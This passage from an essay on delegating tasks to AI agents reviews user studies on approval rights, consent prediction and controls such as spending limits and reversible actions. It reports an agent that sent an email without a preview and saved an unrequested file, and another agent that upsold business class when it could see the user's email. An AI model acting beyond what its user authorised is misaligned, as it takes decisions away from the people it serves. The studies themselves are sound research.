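Someone can hand over most of a task without handing over the authority to make the final decision. One person wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". That agent would do nearly all the work without making any commitments itself. Wheeler and colleagues emphasise this kind of arrangement, but only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked for a right to review, approve or override. People may have taken this right for granted,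 since the question was about how the AI should do the task. They were also only imagining agents, and may feel differently once one has acted for them.

### An email to a professor

Pochampally and colleagues gave 20 computer science students OpenClaw, a real agent that runs on a person's own computer and can read and write files and send messages. The students used it for five tasks with made-up documents and a test email account. It found a payment deadline, emailed a professor, compared internship offers, planned a schedule and checked which version of an assignment to submit.

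Students trusted the agent less with the email (an average of 3.10 out of 5) than with the other tasks (3.80 to 3.95), and they more strongly wanted it to ask first (4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85). All 20 were uneasy that it had sent the email without a preview or confirmation. Checking the assignment had higher stakes, but the agent only named a file, and the students could look for themselves before submitting anything. They couldn't check the email before it went out, and another person would read it.

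The researchers call this delegation regret, meaning regret that an agent acted beyond what its user would have authorised, even though it did the job well. The label doesn't fit the email perfectly, because the task was to draft and send it, and one student acknowledged having told the agent to do so. The students also rated the email as less successful than the other results, at 3.70 against at least 4.30, so its quality may have bothered them too. A schedule file is a clearer example. Nobody had asked for one, and eight students were surprised that the agent had saved it to their folder.

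The student who had asked the agent to send the email explained that they "could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". This is a good reason to show a preview even when the agent has followed its instructions exactly. People often work out what they want to say by reading a draft, so when they ask for an unseen email to be sent, they may not have decided what it should say. The study had only 20 students and one email task, so it can't show how common this is, or whether it mattered more that the email couldn't be unsent or that someone else would see it.

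### Predicting a yes

An agent that asks about everything soon becomes a nuisance, so developers may want software to predict the user's answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this only for decisions about whether an agent may share a particular piece of data with a particular tool. About 200 Americans answered questions about imaginary requests, such as giving a travel site their passport details. A language model then predicted each person's other answers from their earlier ones, some facts about them and the decisions of people with similar views.

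The model was right 85.1% of the time. Always predicting consent would have been right 69% of the time, since 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions were to share. Without any of a person's earlier decisions, the model's accuracy was 66.9%, slightly worse than always predicting consent, but including the person's answers about one to four tasks raised it to 77.7%. The model predicted consent for 15.2% of the requests that people had refused, about 350 in all. For payment details it was right only 59.1% of the time, mostly because it withheld information that people would have shared.

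The model also produced a confidence estimate for each decision, so the researchers could let it decide only when its confidence was fairly high and leave the other requests to the user. Under that rule, it was right 94.4% of the time but decided only 25.9% of the requests. Out of 1,000 requests, it would decide 259, get about 15 of them wrong, and leave 741 to the user. If it decided all 1,000, it would get 149 wrong.

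Participants could answer "always share", "never share", or yes or no "but ask me next time". On average, they chose one of the two "ask me next time" answers more than half the time, and Wu and colleagues excluded those answers from the test that produced these figures. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring whether firm rules are predictable, but for many requests the most accurate prediction would have been that the person wanted the agent to ask.

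People's own decisions about what to share were also far from ideal. When participants wrongly thought a task required some piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A model that predicts these decisions perfectly will overshare as people do, but faster and without their noticing. As in the medical cases, even a correct prediction of what someone would allow isn't consent.

### Approvals, limits and second chances

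The simplest way to limit an agent's authority is to have it ask before every action. This would have satisfied the students with the email, and it gives the principal a chance to change her mind. But it takes time, and people who see many requests stop reading them. If an agent asks the traveller to approve 50 things a week and one of them is a serious mistake, she has to spot it among 49 that look much the same. A long task is also harder to preview when each step depends on the last. Approval works best when the agent asks only about the few actions worth reading about, such as those that other people will see or that can't be undone. The calculations in the discussion of when to ask a question apply here too.

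A spending limit works without her attention. In the flight experiment, asking for a ticket under $200 worked much better than asking for the cheapest one. It brought the gap between rich and struggling users close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But a limit only rules out the worst outcomes. If she sets a limit of £140 for her hotel, the agent can still book the one by the castle. A limit can also rule out something she would have liked. If she allows £100 for a train, the agent will pass over a direct train at £103 and book one at £98 with two changes. And a limit on each purchase does little to protect her from 30 small ones, so she probably needs a monthly limit as well.

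She can also restrict what the agent may do and see. Pochampally and colleagues suggest settings like those on a phone, which might make an agent always ask before sending email but never before searching files. They warn that too many settings can lead people to allow everything or block everything. Withholding data also makes the agent less useful. Without her bank statements, it can't tell that she is rich, but it also can't warn her that a booking would overdraw her account.

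Reversible actions let an agent keep working while leaving its user time to object. It can save a draft, hold a table or buy a ticket she can cancel. Suppose the right to cancel costs a nonrefundable £20, and cancelling a wrong ticket would save her £150. If she would notice every mistake in time, the right is worth buying when the chance of a mistake is above 20/150, or about 13%. If she would notice only half of them, the chance has to be above about 27%.

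She therefore needs a record of what the agent did, short enough that she will read it. Some actions, such as emailing a professor or giving a company a passport number, can't really be undone. Contracts can also be hard to undo. Pasquale and Carter explain that American law already allows software to make binding agreements for people, and that an agent's mistake about privacy terms may not be enough to cancel one. The customer might then have to seek compensation from the developer, and the law on that is still unsettled.

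None of these controls would help the traveller discover the station hotel, because she can't object when the agent leaves out a hotel she doesn't know about. To find it, she could occasionally make the same request to an agent that has no access to her accounts. In one trial by Priyanshu and colleagues, an agent with no information about the user found a $91 economy ticket to Chicago. With access to the user's email, it recommended business class for $601. This check would catch only differences that come from her own data. A commission would affect both answers, so she would have to ask another company's agent to detect it, preferably one that the castle hotel doesn't pay.
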